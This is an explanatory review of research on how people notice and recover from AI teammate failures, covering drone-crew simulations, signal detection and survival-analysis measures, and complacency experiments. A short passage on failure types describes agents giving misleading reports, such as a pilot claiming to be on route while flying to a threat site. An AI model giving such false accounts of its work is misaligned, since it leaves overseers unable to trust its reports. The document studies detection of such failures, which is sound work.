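# How people detect and recover from the failures of AI teammates

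## What counts as a failure, a detection and a recovery

A human-AI team has at least one person and at least one AI agent, which have distinct roles, depend on each other's work and share a goal. Governments, companies and armed forces are trying out such teams in health care, cyber defence and city management, according to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*. The agent will sometimes make an error, and someone then has to notice it, work out what it has affected and put it right, usually while doing their own job. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have looked at this problem for decades, at first mostly with autopilots, alarms and other fairly simple equipment.

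*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes a crew of three that photographs targets from a simulated drone. A navigator supplies the flight plan, a pilot controls altitude and airspeed, and a photographer sets the camera, takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good. They communicate only by text message. The navigator and the photographer are people who believe the pilot is an AI agent. In one of the failures the experimenters staged, the pilot flies on to the next target before the photographer has taken the picture.

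There are five stages between that moment and a usable photograph. The failure begins when the aircraft leaves the target too early. Detection occurs when a crew member recognises the pilot's error and shows it through a message or an action. The detection latency is the time from the start of the failure to its detection. Someone then has to establish the scope of the failure, meaning what it has affected, since when, and whether it is continuing. The team responds, in this case by telling the pilot to turn back. Recovery is the return of the task to an acceptable state, which here means a good photograph within the time limit.

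A crew can get stuck at any of these points. The photographer may be busy with the camera settings and not notice that the aircraft has moved. Or she may notice but treat it as one lost picture, when the pilot also left the previous target early. Both people may know what is wrong, but each waits for the other to write to the pilot. Or one of them may tell the pilot to return, but the pilot misreads the instruction or runs out of time on the way back.

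This order is somewhat simplified. People often learn how far a failure reaches by trying to fix it, and then have to repeat earlier steps. A task can also recover without anyone detecting the failure, for example if the navigator sends the aircraft back over the same target for an unrelated reason. A study that recorded only whether the crew got its photograph would count that as a success. An acceptable state also doesn't have to match the original plan. A crew short of time might do better to give up the missed target and photograph the rest.

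### Teams, supervisors and reviewers

Researchers disagree about how strictly to define a human-AI team. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, an expert committee's review of AI in US military teams, quotes a loose definition from 2007, in which a team is people and AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) use a stricter definition, which requires the agent to have some degree of autonomy and its own role or set of tasks. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, counts 76 empirical studies that meet similar criteria.

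Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) report in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* that the same review also treats communication, information about the agent's intent and a shared mental model (a common picture of the task and of each member's part in it) as defining elements. They object that this emphasis on what the technology can do overshadows the mutual support that makes a group a team. Requiring a shared mental model also comes close to excluding teams in which that model has broken down, which are the ones of interest in a study of failure. Distinct roles, interdependence and a shared goal are enough for a definition. "Shared goal" means only that the agent's work serves the same result as the people's work, without implying that the agent wants anything.

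Even by this minimal definition, many people who work with an AI system are not in a team with it. Some are supervisors, who set the machine's goals, watch it run and step in when something looks abnormal, like a driver who watches the road while the car steers itself. Others are reviewers, who accept, correct or reject finished or proposed work, as an editor does with a machine translation. In one condition of *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people working with several drones, the person can veto the agent's choices, which is close to a reviewer's job despite the study's title. An interdependent teammate, such as the drone photographer, has separate work to do, and that work and the agent's are useless without each other. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction by excluding studies of people who merely use an AI-supported tool.

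The three roles give people different evidence that something is wrong. A supervisor can see the process go wrong as it happens, but has to keep watching through long stretches when nothing does. A reviewer sees the product, but often has very little information about how it was made. A teammate sees only part of the task, but that part tends to stop working when the agent fails. A photographer with no target in view, for example, can tell that something is wrong without monitoring the agent, though she has to notice it while operating a camera. Findings about supervisors may or may not carry over to teammates, so it matters which of the two roles an experiment's participants had. One person can also move between the roles in an afternoon. A programmer might watch an agent run, read the code it produces, and then write a component that has to fit with that code.

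### The dispute over the word "teammate"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known critic of the word "teammate". He argues that designers who promise a teammate will probably not deliver one, and that users will be misled and disappointed. He prefers "supertool", "tele-bot" or "active appliance", because these names make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) explains that, in his view, designing machines as teammates blurs responsibility and produces machines that mimic human sociability, whereas designing them as tools leads to predictable results and clear responsibility.

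Lionel Robert, an information scientist at the University of Michigan, warns in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* that people who treat human-like robots as peers may grow attached to them and misuse them as a result, have false expectations about what the robots are responsible for, and form wrong beliefs about when to use them. Sarkar (2023) objects to the related word "collaboration" because he thinks it takes credit away from the people whose labour is behind AI systems, many of them in the Global South. He considers "tool" or "instrument" more accurate and fairer.

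The National Academies committee grants that Shneiderman's arguments have merit but keeps the word "teammate". Unlike a soldier's gun, helmet or map, an AI system can have a role that interlocks with the soldier's own, and more capable systems need more coordination. The committee, writing in the early 2020s, admits that current systems fall well short of a good teammate, but thinks that spelling out the criteria gives designers something to aim at. It also points out that armed forces have long worked with animals, so a team member need not be human. Nancy Cooke, in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), makes the same comparison and suggests thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. She adds that calling a machine a teammate does not put it in control or make it human-like.

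Later papers go further in treating AI as a teammate. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) presents AI agents as autonomous team members rather than tools. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) write in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of 104 studies, that people should see AI as a genuine teammate. Greater capability alone does not make an agent a teammate, though. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* also calls for common ground, behaviour that each side can predict, and an agent that people can direct.

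Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems for a living, find the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead. Shneiderman probably wouldn't accept that term, since he had already listed it among the appealing names that designers may fail to live up to.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Shneiderman makes a claim about how a word affects users and designers, which experiments could test, while the committee makes a claim about how the work is divided. Both could be right, because the photographer and the pilot do depend on each other, and the label might still lead the photographer to expect help that never comes. This expectation is the main concern when something fails. A human pilot who left a target early would quite likely realise it and say so, and someone who expects the same of an AI pilot has a reason to check it less. In the drone research, at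 least, "teammate" describes a position in the division of work and leaves open who commands and who answers for the result, though the committee reports general agreement that a human should be in charge.

### Kinds of failure

An autonomy failure is an error in the agent's own understanding, decisions or actions. An automation failure is a fault in equipment that the team relies on, such as a display or a communication link. For example, a navigation app has an autonomy failure if it misunderstands which Newcastle the driver means and plans a route to the wrong one, and an automation failure if it plans the right route but the screen freezes. The difference affects the remedy. When a display goes blank, the missing information usually still exists somewhere and a crew member can ask a colleague for it, but asking an agent that has misunderstood the task may produce the same misunderstanding.

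"Automation" and "autonomy" also have an older use, as names for kinds of machine, and this causes some confusion. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes automation as doing a narrow job in a pre-programmed way, while autonomy has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations its designers did not foresee. Its example is a fighter pilot who trusts an autopilot without hesitation but would recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. In a drone crew, an "automation failure" is a broken display, and the agent flying the aircraft may be working perfectly.

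Failures also differ in whether anything calls attention to them. A printer displays a message when paper jams, but a spam filter that hides a job offer fails silently, with no alert. *HIFuzz* (2023), a study of how to test small drones together with their operators, lists a silent failure in which the drone switches to another flight mode without notification and the operator cannot make sense of how it is flying. Silent failures can still leave visible signs, such as the drone's odd flight path or the empty viewfinder in the photographer's case, but somebody has to look at them and realise what they mean.

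Some failures happen once, while others continue until someone stops them. A calendar assistant that books one meeting in the wrong room has made a one-off error. If it has the wrong time zone, it will schedule every meeting at the wrong time until a person corrects the setting, and moving only the meeting someone complained about leaves the others wrong. It can be hard to tell from a single incident which kind of failure has occurred. The drone crew that has lost one photograph does not yet know whether the pilot will leave the next target early too.

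The last distinction is between honest errors and misleading reports. In an honest error, the agent's report matches the information it has, even if that information or the action was wrong. For example, a shopping assistant might order the wrong size of shoe and list that size in its confirmation. A misleading report contradicts the agent's own information, as when the assistant states that an order went through although its record shows that the payment failed. Whether the agent had anything like an intention to deceive is a separate question, which the people affected rarely need to answer first. Demir and colleagues staged such a case as a cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew the aircraft to a site known to be a threat and claimed otherwise. An honest confirmation helps the customer notice the wrong shoe size, but a misleading report makes the error harder to find, so anyone trying to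 establish the scope of the failure needs evidence from another source.

Several of these distinctions can apply to the same failure. The pilot that leaves too early commits a silent autonomy failure, which may be one-off or continuing. If the pilot then reports a completed photograph that it has no record of, the report is also misleading.

### Attention, trust and the hidden pilot

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to come next. The photographer has it if she sees that the aircraft is moving, understands that this prevents her from getting the picture, and foresees that the distance back will grow. In a team, it must also cover the agent, including what the agent is trying to do.

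Lyons and colleagues use "trust" to mean a willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. An assistant may deserve much trust with the wording of a letter and very little with the arithmetic in it, so a single overall level of trust can be too low for the wording and too high for the arithmetic.

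Complacency is checking a machine less often than its actual reliability warrants. Checking only once a week may be about right for a machine that almost never fails and whose failures do little harm.

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong output, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app into a closed road, or miss a hazard because no alarm sounded. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) examines the bias with drones that give their operator incorrect information. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, but a person who checks the machine diligently can still defer to it when they disagree with it.

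In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the machine. In *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), a field trial with volunteer fire departments, researchers hid a drone operator behind a curtain so that the drones would appear fully autonomous. The method lets experimenters study teammates that nobody can build yet and control how and when those teammates fail.

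The AI pilot that abandons its target is a wizard of this kind. A trained experimenter in another room plays the pilot from a script and, as *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* describes, uses a limited vocabulary to imitate a computer. Of the three drone-crew experiments that Demir and colleagues summarise, only one used a working program as the pilot. Experiments with a hidden pilot can show how people respond to the scripted failures, but not how often a real agent would fail in those ways or whether it would fail in ways that nobody anticipated.

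## How detection and recovery are measured

A person who flags everything an agent does will catch every failure, so the number of failures caught means little without the number of false alarms. Signal detection theory combines the two. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as whether a listener heard a faint tone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

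### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, H, is the share of real failures that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct actions that the person wrongly flags. Signal detection theory assumes that each of the agent's actions makes the person checking it suspicious to some degree. Faulty actions arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap because some errors look fine and some correct actions look odd. The person settles on a level of suspicion, called the criterion, and flags whatever exceeds it. With a lower criterion, the person catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

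Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that separate a person's ability to tell faulty actions from correct ones, d′, from the person's readiness to flag, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the number of standard deviations between the average suspicion that faulty actions arouse and the average that correct actions arouse. It is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two kinds of action apart. The value of c is 0 when the criterion lies midway between the two averages, positive when the person is reluctant to flag, and negative when the person flags readily.

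Suppose an agent processes 200 expense claims and gets 10 wrong. The person checking flags 7 of the 10 faulty claims and 19 of the 190 correct ones. H is 0.70 and F is 0.10, which gives z values of about 0.52 and −1.28, a d′ of about 1.81 and a c of about 0.38. This checker can tell faulty claims from correct ones fairly well and leans towards letting claims through. Given one faulty and one correct claim side by side, the same person should pick out the faulty one about 90% of the time.

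Of the 26 flags, 7 are right, or 27%. Now suppose the agent improves and gets only 1 claim in 200 wrong, while the checker's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. An average batch of 200 claims will then produce 0.7 hits and 19.9 false alarms, so about 3% of flags will be right. Although the checker is as good as before, whoever receives the flags will find about 28 false ones for every correct one and may well stop reading them.

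Asking the checker to flag more cautiously doesn't solve this. With the same d′, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about a third of the flags right, but the hit rate would fall to about 10%. When failures are rare, the only way to have both trustworthy flags and a high hit rate is to make faulty actions easier to tell from correct ones. Experiments seldom reproduce this difficulty, because staging one failure in every 200 steps would require a great many steps to collect enough failures to study.

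Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. The checker in the first example judged 178 of 200 claims correctly, or 89%, but someone who never flagged anything would have scored 95%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a less obvious example, from a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One participant gets 84% of both kinds right, while another gets 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones right, averaging 74%. Their d′ values are almost the same, about 2, and they differ mainly in how willing they are to call a face old. Wixted also describes testing only one kind of item as a surprisingly common mistake. The equivalent here would be a study that shows people only faulty AI outputs, which can't be interpreted because it gives a hit rate without a false-alarm rate.

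Separating sensitivity from the criterion also helps in choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because the inspectors' criterion changes while they can still see the faults, so better lighting would not help much. AI advice may also change a person's criterion. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI recommendation can change how much evidence a person demands before deciding, and this can go unseen if a study reports only performance.

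The measures have several weaknesses when applied to AI teammates:

- **Few failures.** With 10 faulty claims, one more or one fewer hit moves d′ from 1.81 to about 2.12 or 1.53. A checker who catches all 10 has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of faulty and of correct items. If each participant meets only one failure, this correction turns every individual hit rate into either 0.75 or 0.25, so individual d′ values are largely a product of the correction.
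- **Unequal spread.** d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and correct actions. Flag-or-pass data cannot test this assumption, though ratings of confidence can.
- **No natural unit.** Expense claims come one at a time, but a drone flies continuously, and a researcher has to decide what counts as one correct action. Nineteen false alarms in 190 minutes of normal flight are 10% of the minutes and 0.17% of the seconds. With the hit rate still at 0.70, the change of unit alone raises d′ from 1.81 to about 3.46.

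The sign of c also depends on what a study counts as a "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a positive value means people tend to reject the AI's advice, whereas in the expense example it means nearly the opposite, that the checker tends to let the agent's work through.

### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Hit rates don't measure how long detection takes, which matters to a crew whose aircraft is flying away from its target. To measure detection latency, a researcher has to decide when the failure began and when someone detected it. If a drone's pilot misreads an altitude, the failure begins with the misreading, but the rest of the crew may see no sign of it until the aircraft settles at the wrong height. Latency measured from the misreading then includes time when nobody else could have noticed. Detection is also hard to time, because a photographer who notices at once but finishes adjusting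 the camera before saying so will appear slow.

The larger problem is how to count failures that nobody notices, because leaving them out of the average latency can make a better crew look much slower. Suppose two crews each face six 300-second failures. The first crew notices three of them, after 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and misses the rest. The second notices all six, after 20, 30, 40, 90, 120 and 180 seconds. The average latency of the noticed failures is 30 seconds for the first crew and 80 for the second, even though the second crew did just as well on three failures and better on the other three.

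Recording each missed failure as 300 seconds ranks the crews correctly, with averages of 165 and 80 seconds. But the 165-second average depends on when the experimenter chose to end the failures. If the missed failures had lasted 600 seconds and still gone unnoticed, the average would have been 315 seconds. It is a fair summary only if the researcher presents it as the average time unnoticed within the first five minutes.

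Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, handles these cases without inventing a detection time. It treats a missed failure as one that lasted at least 300 seconds without detection, and estimates the share of failures still unnoticed at each moment. The method can also use a failure that ended early. Suppose the simulator crashed 35 seconds into one of the three failures that the first crew had not noticed:

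| Seconds since start | Failures still running and unnoticed | What happens | Estimated share unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | Crew notices one | 5/6 = 83% |
| 30 | 5 | Crew notices one | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 35 | 4 | Simulator crashes during one | 67% |
| 40 | 3 | Crew notices one | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 300 | 2 | Both end unnoticed | 44% |

The researcher counts the interrupted failure among those the crew could have noticed until second 35, then removes it from the count. Treating it as a miss would give 50% unnoticed, and discarding it entirely would give 40%. The crew had noticed half of the failures by 40 seconds. If more than half had never been noticed, the researcher could not report such a time and would have to give the share unnoticed at fixed moments instead.

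This calculation assumes that the reason a failure drops out is unrelated to how noticeable it was. That holds when a run ends in a random crash, but if an experimenter stops the run because the crew looks hopelessly lost, the estimate will be too favourable. Latency, like the hit rate, should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because someone who raises an alarm every minute whatever the agent does will "detect" every failure within a minute.

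### Scoring a crew's recovery

In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) compare several measures of recovery in two experiments with the drone crews described earlier. The first experiment had 22 crews and the second had 30, and in both a hidden experimenter played the AI pilot. The simplest measure, called "overcome", is 1 if the crew takes a good photograph of the target that the failure affected and 0 if it doesn't.

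The score is objective and easy to understand, but a crew can get a 1 without understanding the failure. In one staged failure, the pilot misinterprets the altitude or airspeed for a target, and the photographer has to repeat the correct figures until the pilot adjusts. A photographer who repeats them merely because the aircraft isn't ready gets the same 1 as one who has worked out what the pilot got wrong, though only the second has much reason to check whether the pilot got other instructions wrong. A crew can also diagnose the failure correctly but run out of time and get a 0. The requirement for overcoming a simulated cyber-attack is better evidence of detection, because the navigator or photographer had to tell an experimenter playing Intelligence that the aircraft was off route and heading for an enemy-designated area.

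Target processing efficiency distinguishes a quick recovery from a slow one. The score runs from 0 to 1,000 and falls the longer a crew spends within photographing range of a target. In the first experiment, one crew scored 938 on a target with an autonomy failure and another scored 622. The difference could come from slow detection, a slow response or a slow pilot, and the score cannot separate these.

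The ground-truth resilience score compares two targets:

resilience score = efficiency on the next target − efficiency on the failure target

The crew that scored 622 then scored 935 on the next target, which gave it a resilience score of 313. The crew that scored 938 then scored 974, which gave it a resilience score of 36. So the crew that the failure hardly affected has by far the lower "resilience". A crew that does badly on both targets will also have a score near zero. Grimm and colleagues recognise this and sort the crews by their most common pattern. They count 29 that usually did well on both targets, 9 that did badly and then recovered, 19 that did badly on both, and none that did well and then badly. These add up to 57, although only 52 crews took part. Ties between patterns might explain the difference.

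Subtracting one score from another also tends to make the difference correlate with the score that was subtracted. In the first experiment, the resilience score correlated at −0.63 with efficiency on the failure target, and the researchers take this as support for their view that some crews were unaffected and others were recovering. (A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) But the resilience score is calculated by subtracting efficiency on the failure target, so the correlation would be about −0.71 even if the two efficiencies were unrelated and varied equally. The second experiment's correlations for two kinds of failure, −0.67 and −0.76, are also close to that. A crew that had bad luck on one target will tend to do better on the next without having recovered from anything, and this raises its resilience score. Reporting both efficiencies side by side would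 avoid most of this problem.

### Relaxation time

All of these scores measure the result. Grimm and colleagues also adapted a concept from physics, relaxation time, to measure the response as it happened. Relaxation time is the time a disturbed system takes to settle. Their procedure has four steps.

Every second, the simulator records 39 readings of the team and its equipment. Of these, 9 concern messages between team members, 9 concern the vehicle and 21 concern the controls. Each reading becomes a symbol that shows, for example, whether speed is rising, falling, steady or in an alarm state. The combination of symbols in a given second is the state of the system. The researchers call the three groups of readings layers, and they also form a separate state for each layer.

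They then measure how varied the states were over a window of 120 seconds, using Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the window that the system spent in a given state, and the sum runs over all the states that occurred. If nothing changed for the full 120 seconds, the entropy is 0. If the system spent half the window in one state and a quarter in each of two others, it is 1.5 bits. The window moves forward one second at a time, which produces a curve of entropy over time. Grimm and colleagues interpret a rise in the curve as reorganisation, meaning the team has begun to do more varied things.

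Next they compute a 99% confidence interval from the curve's values between the start and end of a failure. Values outside the interval count as extreme.

Finally, the researchers record three "relaxation times", all measured from the start of the failure. The initial time is when the first extreme value occurs, the peak time is when the curve reaches its most extreme value, and the end time is when the last extreme value occurs. They interpret these as marking the beginning of a response, the adaptation and the recovery.

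They repeat the last two steps with a measure of novelty. They predict the next 20 seconds of the entropy curve from similar earlier stretches, then calculate how far the actual curve departs from the prediction.

This method is attractive because a computer could measure relaxation time during a mission, without stopping the crew to ask questions. The researchers hope that it will eventually give teams feedback in real time, but that will work only if relaxation time tracks how well a crew is dealing with a failure.

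### Does relaxation time track performance?

Grimm and colleagues predicted that crews with shorter relaxation times would perform better, which would appear as negative correlations. In the table of their main results, a range covers the initial, peak and end times. The mission score starts at 1,000 and falls with missed targets, time in alarm states and other shortcomings over the whole 40 minutes. In the hybrid failure, the pilot lost its altitude and airspeed display and left the target early.

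| Experiment and failure | Performance measure | Layer and curve | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomy | Efficiency | Vehicle, entropy | −0.32 to −0.33 |
| 1, autonomy | Resilience score | Vehicle, entropy | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| 2, automation | Efficiency | Vehicle, entropy | −0.28 to −0.29 |
| 2, autonomy | Mission score | Vehicle, novelty | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| 2, hybrid | Efficiency | Communication, novelty | −0.52 |
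| 2, hybrid | Overcome | Communication, entropy | −0.37 to −0.43 |
| 2, hybrid | Resilience score | Communication, novelty | 0.51 |
| 2, power-down | Efficiency | Whole system, entropy | −0.39 to −0.40 |
| 2, cyber-attack | Mission score | Vehicle, entropy | −0.44 to −0.53 |
| 2, cyber-attack | Efficiency | Vehicle, novelty | −0.41 to −0.43 |
| 2, cyber-attack | Overcome | Whole system, novelty | −0.46 to −0.47 |
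| 2, cyber-attack | Resilience score | Communication, novelty | 0.51 to 0.52 |

Every significant correlation between the measure and efficiency in the main analyses of both experiments is negative, as predicted. This supports the measure, because the pattern holds across several kinds of failure and chance alone would not usually produce such agreement. The researchers conclude that a faster response predicts a more effective team.

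The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers calculated so many correlations. The first experiment had 192, from two kinds of failure, two curves, four performance measures, four sets of readings (the three layers and the whole system) and three times (initial, peak and end). Thirty-two reached the usual 5% level of significance, compared with about 10 expected by chance if the correlations were independent. Grimm and colleagues therefore concentrate on correlations stronger than 0.3. Only three qualify, those between efficiency and the vehicle layer's three times during autonomy failures. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in efficiency. The 22 crews also contributed several failures each, and treating these as separate observations makes the results look more certain than they are.

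The second experiment did not reproduce that leading result. Relaxation time during autonomy failures had no significant correlation with efficiency, and longer times were associated with better mission scores. The researchers suggest that the mission score behaves differently because it covers the whole mission. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the correlation with efficiency disappeared.

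The larger correlations in the second experiment come from failures that each crew met only once. With about 30 crews, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.36 to be significant, so a table of significant results leaves out anything smaller. The researchers report 41 significant correlations. If they tested the same combinations for all six kinds of failure, they ran 576 correlations, and about 29 would be significant by chance. When they divided the crews by the training they had received, ten to a group, some correlations exceeded 0.6, but several were in the wrong direction or appeared for the wrong kind of failure.

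The resilience score adds little independent support. It subtracts efficiency on the failure target, so anything that correlates negatively with that efficiency will tend to correlate positively with the score. The researchers also had not predicted the direction of the correlation, and were prepared to interpret a positive one as robustness and a negative one as recovery.

### What relaxation time measures

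Even a strong, repeatable correlation would not show that the initial time is related to noticing a failure. Grimm and colleagues compute the 99% interval inside the failure period so that every failure yields an initial time, a peak time and an end time. A crew that noticed nothing still gets all three, because its entropy rises and falls with ordinary flying and some of those values will be extreme compared with the rest. In the survival example, that initial time would count as a detection time even though nobody detected the failure.

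The failure itself can also raise the entropy. In one of the autonomy failures, the pilot repeatedly asks for information it already has, which adds messages to the communication layer whether or not anyone notices the failure. When the pilot leaves a target early, the change in heading shows up in the vehicle layer. In both experiments, entropy was higher during failures than in routine flight. The researchers interpret this as the team adapting, but some of the increase may come from the pilot's scripted misbehaviour. The increase was no larger in crews that performed well than in crews that performed badly.

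The method uses when team members send and read messages but ignores what they write, so "Go back, I haven't got the photo" and "good photo, continue" can produce the same symbol. The window also blurs the timing. In live use it would have to cover the previous 120 seconds, so it would still contain mostly routine flight for the first minute of a failure, and the failures in the first experiment lasted only 300 to 420 seconds.

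The three times also probably don't measure three different things. For the hybrid failure, the initial, peak and end times correlate with efficiency at −0.522, −0.522 and −0.524. Correlations this similar suggest that the times rise and fall together, perhaps because the extreme values form one short cluster. If so, the times cannot separate how quickly a crew responded from how quickly it recovered, which is what they are meant to do.

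Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that the number of correlations makes the results hard to interpret cleanly, and that the method cannot tell whether a team has returned to its old way of working or found a new one. They recommend a simpler experiment with fewer layers and kinds of failure. Such an experiment could also set its threshold using data from routine flight. A crew whose entropy never left the routine range would then have no initial time, and survival analysis could treat it as not having responded by the end of the failure. But to find out when someone noticed the failure, a researcher would do better to read the chat log and record the first message that questions or corrects what the pilot is doing.

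## Noticing a failure while monitoring the machine

A supervisor has to look for failures to notice them, unlike the drone photographer, whose own work stops when the pilot makes a mistake. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that people often do this badly when they have other work at the same time, even if the failure is obvious to anyone who looks. It is harder to say whether they are at fault, because someone who seldom checks a reliable machine may be using their time well.

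### The flight-simulation experiments

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults did three tasks at once in a simple computer flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and ran pumps to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. They also had four gauges to watch, but a software routine did most of that work. When a pointer moved away from its normal position, the routine usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the routine missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the simulation reset the gauge.

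Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the routine's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half of these people and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For everyone else, its reliability switched between the two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all the participants that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

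The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the 11 blocks that followed, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the routine's failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off, so participants had to catch every fault themselves. The constant-reliability group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable-reliability group.

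Several simple explanations for this difference fail. Both groups had been good at watching the gauges by hand during practice, and they responded equally fast. The people who caught more failures did no worse with the joystick or the fuel, so they had not neglected other work to catch them. Parasuraman and colleagues borrow an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that each similar experience strengthens that view. On this account, people don't form a fixed view of a routine whose reliability keeps changing.

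The better-known journal article on this design, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), covers two experiments with 40 people in all and adds a test in which watching the gauges was the only task. People then caught the failures very efficiently, whether the reliability was constant or variable. They could evidently see the faults, and had trouble only when they had to combine the watching with other work. An earlier simulation of air traffic control, in which people only had to monitor, fits this pattern. When a computer aid that normally flagged conflicts between aircraft failed to do so, people with the aid detected those conflicts no less efficiently than people without it, although the simulation's designers had expected them to overlook the conflicts.

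Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, repeated the three-task experiment with 12 people. They moved the gauges to the middle of the screen to test whether people had missed faults only because the gauges were off to one side. The constant-reliability group again did worse.

These experiments are small, and their scripted routine failed far more often than anyone would accept in a real cockpit. Still, the effect does not seem to be limited to beginners. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs in both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

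### Causes of missed failures

The comparison between doing one task and doing three suggests that attention is a cause. People who hand a job to a machine watch that job less and spend the time on the jobs they still do themselves. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested this with experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict between aircraft without an automated aid than with one that failed to flag it. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often.

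Where people look cannot fully explain why they miss failures, because moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not help them notice more. A person can look straight at a pointer while thinking about fuel. Eye-tracking therefore gives good evidence that someone did not check a gauge, but weaker evidence that they did.

Attention also declines with time, even in people who have nothing else to do. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals, had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that, he reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. People who watched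 for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car also detected fewer as the drive went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They found the job stressful, so the decrement probably doesn't happen just because people relax.

The vigilance decrement does not explain the flight-simulation result very well. Both groups spent the same time on task, but detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability instead of falling from a high level, and it improved in the group with variable reliability.

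People also miss failures because failures are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. People who nearly always find nothing learn to stop searching sooner and to require more evidence before they report a find (a shift in criterion), so they miss more tools even though the tools are no harder to see.

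Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key out of habit. Someone who has pressed "no" fifty times in a row may press it again and realise a moment too late that there was a tool. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in a more realistic baggage search, even when they could correct their answers. The effect is probably real for difficult searches, but an interface that allows corrections should remove part of it.

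The flight simulation did not clearly show that people miss more failures when failures are rare. In the constant-reliability condition, some people had two failures to catch in each ten-minute block and others had seven, but their detection rates did not differ significantly, which Parasuraman and colleagues call somewhat surprising. The subgroups were small, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, and even two failures per block is frequent compared with one target in a hundred pictures.

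A failure is especially easy to miss if it is the machine's first. Someone who has watched a machine work perfectly has no example of what its failures look like and no evidence that it fails at all. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied people monitoring a machine that failed only once in a 30-minute session. People who also had other tasks were less likely to catch the failure than people doing a simple monitoring task. Fewer people caught it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

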